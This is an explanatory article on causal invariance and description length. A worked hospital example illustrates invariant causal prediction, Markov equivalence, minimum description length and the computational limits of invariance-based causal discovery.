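# Causal invariance and compressed representations: why predictions that hold across environments are argued to capture shared structure

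## Background: environments, mechanisms and description length

Causal invariance is the property that an outcome keeps the same relation to its direct causes while other things change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea in economics back to Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed in the 1940s that changing one equation of an economic system leaves the others as they were. Herbert Simon is credited with a related criterion, that the true causal order is the one that stays fixed under the right sort of intervention.

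Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea because a model that has learned only associations is accurate while conditions match those in training but can be arbitrarily wrong once they change. Separate work on minimum description length judges a model by how short a description of the data it allows. Several researchers have combined the two approaches. They reason that if causal mechanisms are what differing datasets have in common, then stating each mechanism once should give the shortest description of all the datasets together, and a learner that favors short descriptions should find it.

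### Distributions and environments

A conditional distribution, written P(Y | X), gives the probability of each value of Y when the value of X is known. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of weather stations, with altitude A and average annual temperature T. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so P(A) differs between them, and so does the joint distribution P(A, T), which gives the probability of each pair of values. P(T | A) should be nearly the same in both countries, because the same physics makes high places cold. P(A | T), the distribution of altitudes at a given temperature, is less stable because it also depends on how many high stations each country has.

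An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, country or experiment, in which data come from one fixed probability distribution. Austria and Switzerland, for example, are two environments here. Most machine learning uses pooled training, which combines the data from all environments and fits a single predictor with the lowest average error.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture (80% in one country, say, and 90% in another), and most photographs of camels show desert. The network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, which means that its relation to the target changes between environments. The difference between 80% and 90% is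 evidence of that change, and it is lost when the data from the two countries are shuffled together.

### Direct causes, mechanisms and interventions

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the nodes are altitude, temperature and snow cover, and altitude affects snow cover only through temperature, then temperature is a direct cause of snow cover and altitude is an indirect one.

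Each variable gets its value from an assignment:

X_i := f_i(direct causes of X_i, U_i)

Here f_i is a function and U_i is noise, standing for everything the graph leaves out. Together they fix the conditional distribution of the variable given its direct causes, and that conditional distribution is the variable's mechanism. A variable with no causes in the graph, like altitude, simply has its own distribution as its mechanism. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution equals the product of the mechanisms:

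P(X_1, …, X_n) = P(X_1 | direct causes of X_1) × … × P(X_n | direct causes of X_n)

This product is the causal factorisation. For the weather stations it is P(A) P(T | A). The rules of probability also allow P(T) P(A | T), which gives the same joint distribution, but its factors do not correspond to any process in the world. The independence condition fails whenever an unobserved variable influences two of the observed ones.

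An intervention is an outside change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention fixes a variable at some value regardless of its causes. A soft intervention alters the function or the noise, so the variable still responds to its causes, but differently. A new law or a replaced instrument counts as an intervention even if nobody intended it as one. Schölkopf and colleagues use umbrellas to show how intervening differs from observing. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

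Schölkopf and colleagues propose the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. The first part matters for prediction in new environments, and the second for how briefly the mechanisms can be described. The principle is an assumption, since probability theory does not guarantee that a mechanism can change by itself.

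### A running example

Three binary variables form a chain, X → Y → Z, and the task is to predict Y. For example, X could represent exposure to an infection, Y illness, and Z the recorded result of a laboratory test for the illness. The environments are three hospitals, A, B and C. Data from A and B are available for training, and C is new.

| Environment | P(X = 1) | Probability that Y equals X | Probability that Z equals Y | Probability that Y = 1 when Z = 1 |
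|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The first three columns of numbers define the example, and the last follows from them. Hospital B has fewer exposed patients than A and a less careful laboratory. The laboratory in C usually records a positive result as 0. In the terms above, interventions have changed the mechanisms of X and Z but not that of Y.

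X is therefore an invariant predictor of Y. An invariant predictor is a set of variables, or a function of them, such that the target's conditional distribution given it is the same in every environment considered. Z is a spurious feature, although it predicts Y better than X does in A and B. Guessing that Y equals Z is right 95% of the time in A and 85% in B, but only 10% in C. Guessing that Y equals X is right 80% of the time in all three.

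Arjovsky and colleagues work through a similar example with real-valued variables and Gaussian noise. A least-squares prediction of Y from its cause has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. The coefficient for predicting Y from its effect changes with the noise level and is about 0.95 in one of their two training environments and about 0.98 in the other. The noise in Y also varies between environments, so only the average of Y given its cause stays fixed, whereas the hospitals share the whole conditional distribution.

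### Several graphs for one distribution

Unlimited data from hospital A alone would fit the chain X → Y → Z and the reversed chain Z → Y → X equally well. In the reversed chain, Z is 1 with probability 0.5, Y equals Z with probability 0.95, and X equals Y with probability 0.80. Both chains give every combination of values the same probability. For example, the probability that all three variables equal 1 is 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.38 in the original chain and 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.38 in the reversed chain.

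Such graphs are Markov equivalent, which means that they imply the same conditional independences. The chain X → Y → Z implies only one, that X carries no further information about Z once Y is known. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) cites a test for equivalence that Verma and Pearl proved in 1990. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same connections, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a place where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z are equivalent because they have the same connections and no v-structures. X → Y ← Z has a v-structure, so it is not equivalent to them. In that graph, X and Z are independent until Y is known.

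With only two variables, causal structure is even harder to infer from the joint distribution. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and all three explanations can produce the same set of joint distributions.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the graph. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, report that for small graphs the average Markov equivalence class has fewer than four members if every graph is equally probable. But this average gives more weight to dense graphs, and useful causal graphs are more likely to be sparse. For random graphs with a bounded average number of neighbours per variable, they prove that the expected size of the class grows almost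 exponentially with the number of variables. If unobserved common causes or feedback loops are allowed, the expected size grows exponentially even when every graph is equally probable. Restricting the form of the functions or getting data from interventions can reduce the ambiguity.

Data from hospital B break the tie only if one assumes that environments differ in few mechanisms, because the reversed chain can also reproduce hospital B perfectly. Between A and B, the causal factorisation P(X) P(Y | X) P(Z | Y) needs two new factors and keeps P(Y | X). The reversed factorisation P(Z) P(Y | Z) P(X | Y) needs three. P(Z = 1) falls from 0.50 to 0.42, the probability that Y = 1 when Z = 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.78, and the probability that X = 1 when Y = 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.63.

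The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, stated by Schölkopf and colleagues, holds that small changes in a distribution should usually not affect all the causal factors at once. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) reports that, under this hypothesis, differences between environments can determine the direction of a single arrow between two variables, with no restriction on the form of the functions. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) explains that without an assumption of this kind, if one does not know which variables the interventions hit, a new environment could come from separate interventions on every variable. Even many environments then narrow the graph down only to its Markov equivalence class.

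### Description length

The minimum description length principle treats learning as compression, because any regularity in data allows a shorter description of it. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. A string that repeats 0001 can be compressed to a one-line program, a string of fair coin tosses almost certainly cannot be compressed, and a string of random digits with four times as many 0s as 1s falls in between.

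The simplest version of the minimum description length principle uses a two-part code. The description length of data D under a hypothesis H is L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to encode the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to encode the data given the hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total.

An efficient code gives short codewords to probable outcomes, because short codewords are scarce (there are only two of length one, four of length two, and so on). An outcome of probability p gets −log2 p bits, so an outcome of probability 1/2 gets one bit and one of probability 1/8 gets three. If the data come from a given distribution, no other code is shorter on average than the one built from that distribution.

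Encoding a parameter fitted to n samples takes about ½ log2 n bits. For example, n samples determine a probability only to within roughly 1/√n, so encoding it more precisely is not useful. That leaves about √n distinguishable values, and specifying one of them takes log2 √n = ½ log2 n bits. With 1,000 samples, there are about 32 such values, so encoding the parameter takes about 5 bits.

Suppose a sender must transmit Y for 1,000 patients from hospital A to a receiver who already has the list of X values. Half the patients are ill, so sending Y directly takes 1 bit per patient, or 1,000 bits. If the sender first transmits the rule that Y equals X with probability 0.80, each patient who fits the rule takes −log2 0.80 = 0.32 bits and each exception takes −log2 0.20 = 2.32 bits, an average of 0.72. The whole message then takes about 722 bits for the data and 5 for the rule. Separate probabilities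 for exposed and unexposed patients would add another 5 bits without shortening the data, since the two probabilities are equal.

The description length of the hypothesis is defined in a less principled way than that of the data given the hypothesis. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. For many kinds of model, any fixed code leads to the right hypothesis given enough data, but with small samples the choice of code can determine which hypothesis is selected. An idealised version avoids picking a code by hand and uses the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant, though the constant can still matter for short data. No algorithm can compute the length in general.

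### Two senses of compression

The literature uses "compression" in two senses. The first is using fewer bits to describe something, either a model and the data, as in the two-part code, or a whole set of distributions when there are several environments. The second is keeping little information about the inputs in a representation, which is a function of the inputs that a learner uses to make predictions. The information bottleneck, a method that trades the size of a representation against its usefulness for prediction, compresses in the second sense.

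Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, observe that the two notions developed separately and that it was unclear whether they were aspects of one property or only shared a name. They find a link when the learner builds its representation from the training data. In that case, the usual measure of how far a representation compresses its inputs needs a correction for how much the function computing it depends on those data. On average, this correction is no larger than the number of bits needed to describe the network's parameters. Without the correction, the measure can be badly misleading. In a construction by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, the function memorises its training set and still counts as compressive.

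In the hospital example, the inputs for predicting Y are X and Z, one bit each. Keeping only X halves the size of the inputs. Keeping only Z does too, and it predicts Y better in hospitals A and B. Small size alone therefore gives no reason to prefer X, the cause of Y. Any such reason has to come from comparing environments, where P(Y | X) is the factor that stays the same and so has to be described only once.

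### The argument in five steps

The case for a connection between causes, stable predictions and short descriptions runs as follows.

1. Environments differ because interventions have changed a few mechanisms and left the rest alone.
2. The target's mechanism is therefore stable, provided that no intervention has touched it: given its direct causes, the target has the same distribution everywhere.
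3. Stability can then serve to find the mechanism. With data from several environments, one looks for the predictors whose relation to the target does not change.
4. A mechanism that several environments share need be stored only once, so a description in terms of mechanisms is short.
5. A learner that has the shared mechanism predicts well in a new environment, and has to relearn only what changed.

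Few works defend every step of the argument. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, supply the middle part with invariant causal prediction, a method that searches for stable sets of predictors. Liang and colleagues remark that shared mechanisms need compressing only once, and build on this a weaker notion, algorithmic causality, in which the direction of an arrow is a property of the program that compression selects. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) gives the usual reason for the last step, which is that a causal model needs only partial adaptation after a sparse shift, while a learner with a non-causal factorisation must retune all of it.

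Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, come closest to asserting the full chain, for brains as well as artificial networks. They argue that a predictor relying on unstable correlations needs extra bits, an "exception tax" that grows roughly in proportion to the shifts that reverse those correlations. On their account, stable relations match causal mechanisms only where environments supply plenty of interventions and the causal structure is roughly modular. They also concede that "compression can generate compact fictions". The proposal is theoretical, with predictions still to be tested.

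The stability of the target's mechanism (step 2) is the least disputed step. Peters and colleagues prove it for linear models in which no intervention acts on the target and the noise in the target is independent of its causes. Disagreement is mostly about how often those conditions hold. That environments differ in only a few mechanisms (step 1) is a hypothesis about the world, and it may be true in some fields but not in others.

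Whether stability can identify the mechanism (step 3) is disputed. Peters and colleagues themselves note that several sets of variables may be stable across the available environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) calls it "generally impossible" to identify broadly invariant predictors from a small range of environments without further conditions.

Storing a shared mechanism once (step 4) is hard to dispute as a way to shorten a description. The stronger claim that the causal factorisation is the shortest of all often accompanies this idea, but it is disputed. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) asserts that the true causal factorisation is "always shorter to describe" than a non-causal one, even for a single distribution over two variables.

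The claim that an invariant predictor will predict well in new environments (step 5) is also disputed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a simple setting in which the method of Arjovsky and colleagues picks an invariant predictor that does worse outside the training environments than another it could have chosen. Critics also ask whether a learner should give up a feature like the laboratory entry when it predicts better than the cause in every hospital seen so far.

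## The case that stable predictions reveal direct causes

A target keeps the same relation to its direct causes as long as nothing intervenes on the target itself. Using stability to find causes requires the reverse inference, that a relation is causal because it has stayed the same. This is riskier, because a non-causal relation can also stay the same if nothing disturbs it. Economists discussed the problem in the 1940s, and statisticians have since developed a procedure for making the inference with a known error rate.

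### Autonomy and invariance under intervention

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, called the problem one of autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. He gave the example of a car whose speed is tested on a flat, dry road. The tests would give an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, which a driver could use, but the relation could stop holding as soon as any working part changed. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are much more autonomous, because each describes some part of the car regardless of what happens in the other parts.

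Haavelmo measured a relation's autonomy by how many of the economy's conceivable structures would satisfy it. A relation derived by combining several others is never more autonomous than they are, and is usually less so. In the hospital example, the probability of illness given the laboratory result, P(Y | Z), depends on all three mechanisms, so a change in any of them can alter it. P(Y | X) is itself one of the mechanisms and does not depend on the other two.

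A relation can persist without being autonomous, because autonomy concerns what would happen under hypothetical changes, while persistence depends on which changes actually occur. The pedal relation, for example, could persist for years in a well-maintained car driven on flat roads. Haavelmo thought that logic alone could not identify the autonomous relations, and he called finding them "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge".

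Others thought that observed invariance could be evidence about causal relations. In a discussion with Haavelmo printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the statistician Herman Wold said that H. Working had made a first attempt in 1934 to use invariance to judge the direction of a causal relation.

The philosopher James Woodward later argued, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), that a causal relation must hold under at least some interventions on the variables that appear in it. Holding under some changes is not enough, because almost any relation does. If all the coins in someone's pocket are dimes, they will still be dimes after a change of government in China. The relation between barometer readings and storms fails Woodward's requirement. A falling barometer predicts storms because low atmospheric pressure causes both, but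 if someone sets the dial at random and nails it in place, the readings no longer predict storms. The ideal gas law meets the requirement, because heating a gas at constant volume raises its pressure.

Woodward's definition of an intervention is stricter than a change to some mechanisms that leaves the others alone. An intervention on X, for the purpose of testing whether X affects Y, has to meet four conditions:

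- It changes the value of X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
- The relation under test predicts that Y will change as a result.
- It affects Y only through X.
- It is uncorrelated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path through X.

Woodward acknowledges that the definition uses causal terms and so cannot explain causation in non-causal language. But it refers only to causal relations other than the one from X to Y, so a researcher can use it to test whether X causes Y without assuming the answer.

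To apply this test directly, researchers must know which variable an intervention acted on. Those who compare hospitals or countries often know only that the data come from different settings.

### The invariance assumption

Peters and colleagues designed invariant causal prediction for such data. Suppose there are p candidate predictors, with values X^e in environment e, and a target Y^e. The invariance assumption says that some set S* of the predictors, with one vector of coefficients γ* that is non-zero only for members of S*, satisfies the following equation in every environment:

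Y^e = μ + X^e γ* + ε^e

Here μ is a constant. The noise ε^e is independent of the predictors in S* and has the same distribution in every environment. The predictors can have any distribution, and it can differ between environments.

Peters and colleagues deliberately kept the word "cause" out of this assumption, but their Proposition 1 connects it to direct causes. Suppose that linear assignments generate the variables, the causal graph has no cycles, and the environments arise from interventions on variables other than Y. Then the direct causes of Y satisfy the assumption. This is because interventions on other variables do not alter Y's own assignment, so in every environment Y is the same weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise that has the same distribution and is independent of those causes.

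The result does not require a linear model. In the general version, Y^e = g(X^e_S*, ε^e), where X^e_S* are the predictors in S*, and the function g and the noise distribution are the same in every environment. This is equivalent to Y having the same conditional distribution given S* in every environment. If g and the noise distribution are shared, so is the conditional distribution. Conversely, if the conditional distribution is shared, one can take ε to be a random number between 0 and 1 and let g return the corresponding quantile of that distribution. The hospital example requires this version because its variables are binary.

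Predictions based on indirect causes may not hold across environments. Suppose crowded housing raises exposure to an infection, and exposure causes illness. If one town hands out masks, crowding leads to less exposure there, so the illness rate at a given level of crowding falls, but the illness rate among exposed people stays the same. Predictions based on only some of the direct causes can also fail, because the omitted causes may be more common in one environment than another.

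### Testing every subset

Several sets of predictors can satisfy the invariance assumption at once, and the data do not show which of them contains the direct causes. Peters and colleagues therefore keep only what all the surviving sets have in common:

1. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that Y has the same relation to S in all environments. The test has level α, which means that it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α (0.05, for example).
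2. Output the variables that belong to every subset that passed. If no subset passed, output nothing.

Two tests can check whether a linear model's predictions hold across environments. The first fits a regression to all the environments except one, predicts the outcomes in the remaining environment, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. It repeats this for each environment. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) have the same mean and variance in each environment. For binary variables, a test can compare across environments how often Y = 1 among cases with the same predictor values.

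The candidate predictors X and Z give four subsets to test across hospitals A and B. The table shows the true probabilities, as if each hospital had unlimited data.

| Subset | Probability compared | A | B | Mechanisms it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | P(Y = 1) | 0.50 | 0.38 | those of X and Y | fails |
| Z | P(Y = 1) when Z = 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | those of X, Y and Z | fails |
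| X and Z | P(Y = 1) when X = 1 and Z = 1 | 0.987 | 0.958 | those of Y and Z | fails |
| X | P(Y = 1) when X = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | that of Y | passes |

X also passes among unexposed patients, whose probability of illness is 0.20 in both hospitals. No other subset passes, so the procedure returns X, the direct cause.

The failure of X and Z together looks marginal in the table, but it is clearer for unexposed patients with a positive test result. Their probability of illness is 0.83 in A and 0.59 in B. If the sample were too small to detect even this difference, the procedure would accept both X alone and X with Z. The output would still be X, because it is the only variable the two sets share.

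### Why the guarantee holds

Theorem 1 of Peters and colleagues states that if the invariance assumption holds for a set S* and each test has level α, then the output Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

With probability at least 1 − α, the output contains no variable from outside S*. S* is one of the subsets tested, and the output is the intersection of the subsets that pass. If S* passes, the output cannot contain anything outside it. The output can therefore be wrong only if the test rejects S*, which happens with probability at most α because the hypothesis for S* is true.

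The procedure runs 2^p tests but needs no correction for multiple testing, because its guarantee depends only on the test of S*. Wrongly accepting another subset adds a set to the intersection, which can only remove variables from the output. Rejecting another subset may add variables to the output, but they all belong to S* as long as S* is accepted.

The proof also makes no assumption about how much the environments differ. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the output is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the statement is true but uninformative. If the environments differ only a little, many subsets pass and share few members. Too little variation therefore makes the method miss causes, but the risk of including false ones stays at α or below.

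Suppose we change the hospital example so that half the patients in B are exposed, as in A, while the laboratories still differ. P(Y = 1) is then 0.50 in both hospitals, so the empty set passes, as does X. Z alone still fails (0.95 against 0.85), and so does X with Z. The empty set and X have no members in common, so the method returns nothing. More patients would not help, because the empty set is invariant across these two hospitals.

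Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, regard this as a serious practical weakness, because the output easily becomes the empty set when there are too few interventions. The theorem also applies to any set that satisfies the invariance assumption, so it protects against false causes only if the direct causes form such a set. They may not if an intervention acts on the target or if a hidden variable affects both the target and its causes.

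### Which interventions are informative

In the version of the example with equal exposure, the hospitals differ only in their laboratories, which rules out Z as a cause but does not establish X as one. Suppose instead that both laboratories are 95% accurate and that exposure differs as it did originally. The empty set fails, and so does Z alone (0.95 against 0.92). X passes, and so does X with Z, because the mechanisms of Y and Z are the same in both hospitals. The method returns X, the variable these two subsets share. Changing the cause was enough to identify it, even though the misleading relation between Z and Y given X stayed the same.

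Peters and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for linear models with Gaussian noise. A direct cause of Y is the youngest if no directed path leads from it to another direct cause. If every other direct cause has an arrow to the youngest one, a single intervention on the youngest is enough to identify all the direct causes, even if the researcher does not know where the intervention took place. The result excludes coincidental values of the coefficients. Interventions on effects of Y rule out only those effects as direct causes.

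Without assumptions about the graph, more interventions are needed to guarantee finding every direct cause. It is sufficient to intervene on each predictor separately, either fixing it at a value other than its usual mean or changing its noise. Another sufficient condition is a single additional environment in which the noise of all the predictors changes at once, by independent random amounts. This second condition can be easier to meet when researchers don't control which variables they disturb. Peters and colleagues give the example of gene-deletion experiments with unintended effects on other genes.

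Fixing a variable at its usual mean can conceal a cause. Suppose Y = X2 + X3 + ε_Y, where X2 is noise, X3 = −X2 + ε3, and X2 and ε3 have the same distribution with mean zero. Without interventions, Y = ε3 + ε_Y, because X2 raises Y directly and lowers it equally through X3. Fixing X2 at 0 leaves this unchanged, and fixing X3 at 0 gives Y = X2 + ε_Y, which has the same distribution. Since Y's distribution is the same in all three environments, the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test, and the method finds neither cause even though each was intervened on.

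### Simulations, schools and yeast genes

Peters and colleagues compared their method, invariant causal prediction, with others on simulated linear systems, using 100 settings and 1,000 datasets for each. It recovered the exact set of direct causes more often than any other method in 23 settings. LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from non-Gaussian noise, did best in 54. But invariant causal prediction was better at avoiding false causes, keeping its rate of including at least one within the intended 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some settings.

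They also applied the method to records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools, to find causes of completing a bachelor's degree. They created the environments themselves by separating pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college from those who lived farther away. Such a split is legitimate if the dividing variable is not an effect of the target and does not directly influence it. The 13 attributes gave 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 passed.

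Because so many subsets survive, both the existence and the size of an effect are uncertain. The method therefore fits a regression on each surviving subset and takes the union of the confidence intervals. At the 90% level, only two unions excluded zero. A higher test score appeared to raise the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree appeared to lower it. These findings are plausible, but Peters and colleagues had no experiment to check them against.

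The yeast study did have such a check. Its data give the activity of 6,170 genes in two environments: 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. When Peters and colleagues tested whether one gene affects another, they withheld the strain lacking the first gene so they could check the answer against it. They also left out any strain lacking the second gene, because deleting that gene would be an intervention on the target.

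An effect counted as confirmed if deleting the first gene moved the second gene's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its distribution in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of pairs chosen at random meet this criterion. Of the eight effects inferred by invariant causal prediction that could be checked against the withheld strains, six met it.

The other methods did not provide significance levels, so Peters and colleagues took the eight strongest effects from each:

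| Method | Confirmed out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 6 |
| Graph search using the deletion data (GIES) | 2 |
| Effects estimated from a graph fitted to ordinary samples (IDA) | 2 |
| Correlation in all samples | 2 |
| Correlation in ordinary samples | 1 |

Random guessing would confirm two or fewer about 95% of the time, so none of the alternatives did detectably better than chance.

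This is good evidence that stability can help find causes, but eight effects are a small sample and the success rate varied with the settings. A different method of choosing candidate genes gave five confirmed effects out of eight. A weaker requirement on how well the model had to fit gave nine out of 21, which is still far above 9.2%. The study does not show that the causes were direct, because deleting a gene also affects genes that it influences only through other genes.

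Two of the eight claims failed the check, although Peters and colleagues had set the significance level so that the chance of even one false claim would be at most 1% if the theorem's assumptions held. They suggest possible reasons, including hidden variables, nonlinear relations and deletions that altered other parts of the network. The check may also have missed a real effect.

### The cost of the search

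The number of subsets doubles with each additional predictor. Twenty-five predictors have more than 33 million subsets, and the yeast data have thousands of genes. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that invariant causal prediction and a later method both took over half an hour with 25 predictors. The later method replaces the separate tests with a single regression objective, but it is still slow because minimising that objective involves going through the subsets.

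Peters and colleagues suggest several ways to shorten the search. It can stop as soon as two accepted subsets have no members in common, because the output must then be empty. If the target has at most s direct causes, only subsets of up to s variables need testing. An ordinary regression method can also be used first to select a short list of candidates. If this list includes all the direct causes with probability at least 1 − α, the final output is free of false causes with probability at least 1 − 2α. For the yeast data, they selected ten candidates per target and tested subsets of up to three, which leaves 176 subsets for each target.

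Gu and colleagues show that no fast algorithm is likely to work in every case. They consider a simplified problem with two environments, linear relations and known exact covariances, and ask whether any non-empty set of predictors has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

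The proof starts from the standard logic problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Gu and colleagues convert each formula into a pair of environments that has an invariant set exactly when the formula has such an assignment. The invariance problem remains hard even when the environments differ enough to identify the right answer, so the difficulty is not due to a shortage of data.

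Aiming only for accurate coefficients, rather than the exact set of variables, does not help either. Gu and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm for invariant prediction can guarantee a reasonable error in general, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant variables, by contrast, fast methods can predict well even when they select some wrong variables. Gu and colleagues conclude that learning causes from data is fundamentally harder than detecting associations.

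This result concerns the worst case, and an efficient method can exist if the environments differ in a restricted way. Wang and colleagues consider linear systems in which each environment adds its own random disturbances to the predictors but not to the target. They also use a different criterion of invariance, requiring a predictor's average squared error to be the same in every environment.

They illustrate the criterion with a chain like that of the hospitals. X1 is noise, Y equals X1 plus noise of variance 1, and X2 equals Y plus noise. The variance of X1 and of the noise in X2 differs between environments. If it is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, the best linear prediction within each environment has the following average squared errors:

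| Predictors | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| X1 (the cause) | 1 | 1 |
| X2 (the effect) | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the cause has equal errors, although using both variables gives smaller errors in both environments.

To avoid checking subsets one at a time, Wang and colleagues search over all coefficient vectors b at once. Their method minimises

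largest error + γ × (number of environments) × (largest error − average error)

The vector b has one error in each environment. If γ is 0, the method minimises only the largest of these errors. As γ grows, the method penalises differences between the errors more heavily, and in the limit it allows only vectors whose errors are all equal.

Equal prediction errors across environments identify the causal coefficients if some environments have stronger disturbances than others. Specifically, there must be two groups of environments, and a choice of weights within each, for which the weighted average disturbance is larger in one group than in the other for every combination of predictors. Two environments can be enough, however many predictors there are.

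This follows from the formula for the error of b, which in every environment is the sum of a constant, a term proportional to the difference between b and the causal coefficients, and a term quadratic in that difference. Only the quadratic term depends on the environment, and it increases with the strength of the disturbances. Subtracting one group's average error from the other's therefore leaves only a quadratic term, which is positive unless b equals the causal coefficients. If b has the same error in every environment, the result is zero, so b must equal the causal coefficients.

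This argument does not require the noise in Y to be independent of Y's causes, so Wang and colleagues can allow hidden variables that affect both Y and its causes, as long as these variables have the same influence in every environment.

Disturbing every predictor is not always enough. Wang and colleagues describe three environments that each disturb a different one of three predictors, all with equal strength. Several coefficient vectors then have equal errors. Adding an environment with no disturbances would meet the condition, because the average disturbance over the other three exceeds zero for every combination of predictors.

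The quantity to be minimised is not convex, so a gradient method, which repeatedly moves b in the direction that reduces the quantity fastest, could in principle stop at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their condition, any point where the method can stop is close to the causal coefficients when γ is large. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of predictors instead of exponentially.

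Gu and colleagues offer a compromise for linear systems in general. They start from pooled least squares and add a penalty on each variable's coefficient, with more weight on variables whose inclusion could make the best predictions differ more between environments. Calculating these weights can require a search over subsets of variables, so the researcher chooses how much computation to use. A little is enough if the relations among the variables have a suitably simple structure. With no penalty, the result is the pooled prediction, and as the penalty increases, it moves continuously toward the causal one. Intermediate penalties still allow some use of variables like the background in the cow photographs, which improves predictions wherever most cows stand on grass.

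## The case that shared mechanisms give the shortest description of many distributions

Invariant causal prediction tests which relations with a single target variable stay the same when the environment changes. Description length can be used to compare complete models, which cover every variable in every environment. Stating a shared mechanism only once shortens such a model, but whether this favours the true causal order depends on which mechanisms change.

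### The count for ten hospitals

Suppose the infection example covers ten hospitals. Exposure and laboratory accuracy differ between hospitals, but exposure leads to illness in the same way at all of them. Each laboratory now has two error rates, one for ill patients and one for healthy patients. The mechanism of Y is also described by two numbers, the probability of illness with exposure and the probability without it.

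The causal factorisation takes 32 numbers, with 10 for P(X), 2 for P(Y | X) and 20 for P(Z | Y). The reversed chain, Z → Y → X, takes 50, with 10 for P(Z), 20 for P(Y | Z) and 20 for P(X | Y), because all three factors differ in every hospital. A sender could also ignore the structure and list each hospital's joint distribution. Three binary variables have eight combinations of values, and the eight probabilities sum to 1, so each distribution takes seven numbers and all ten take 70.

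With 1,024 patients per hospital, a number fitted to one hospital takes ½ log2 1,024 = 5 bits. The two numbers in P(Y | X) take about 6.7 bits each, because they are fitted to all 10,240 patients, which justifies greater precision. The totals are about 163 bits for the causal factorisation, 250 for the reversed chain and 350 for the joint tables.

All three models can reproduce the ten distributions, so the patients' records take the same number of bits under each. At hospital A's rates, that is about 2 bits per patient, or some 20,000 bits in total. The comparison between the two chains therefore depends only on their 87-bit difference, which is a tiny part of the message. The 100-bit difference between the reversed chain and the joint tables is unrelated to causal direction. It arises because neither chain has an arrow between X and Z.

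The next table gives the number of parameters for the true chain and the two graphs that are Markov equivalent to it. In each row, the listed mechanisms differ in all ten hospitals and the others stay the same.

| Mechanisms that change | X → Y → Z (true) | X ← Y → Z | X ← Y ← Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 23 | 23 | 32 |
| Y | 23 | 32 | 50 |
| X | 14 | 32 | 50 |
| X and Z | 32 | 50 | 50 |
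| X, Y and Z | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The causal order has no advantage if every mechanism changes in every environment or if none changes. Its advantage is largest when only X changes, because a change at the start of the chain alters every factor of the reversed chain.

When only the laboratories change, the true chain and X ← Y → Z have descriptions of equal length. More such hospitals would not break the tie, because each adds two numbers to both models. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review of methods for finding causal graphs, notes more generally that repeating an uninformative intervention need not settle the remaining directions. Invariant causal prediction had the same difficulty with such data.

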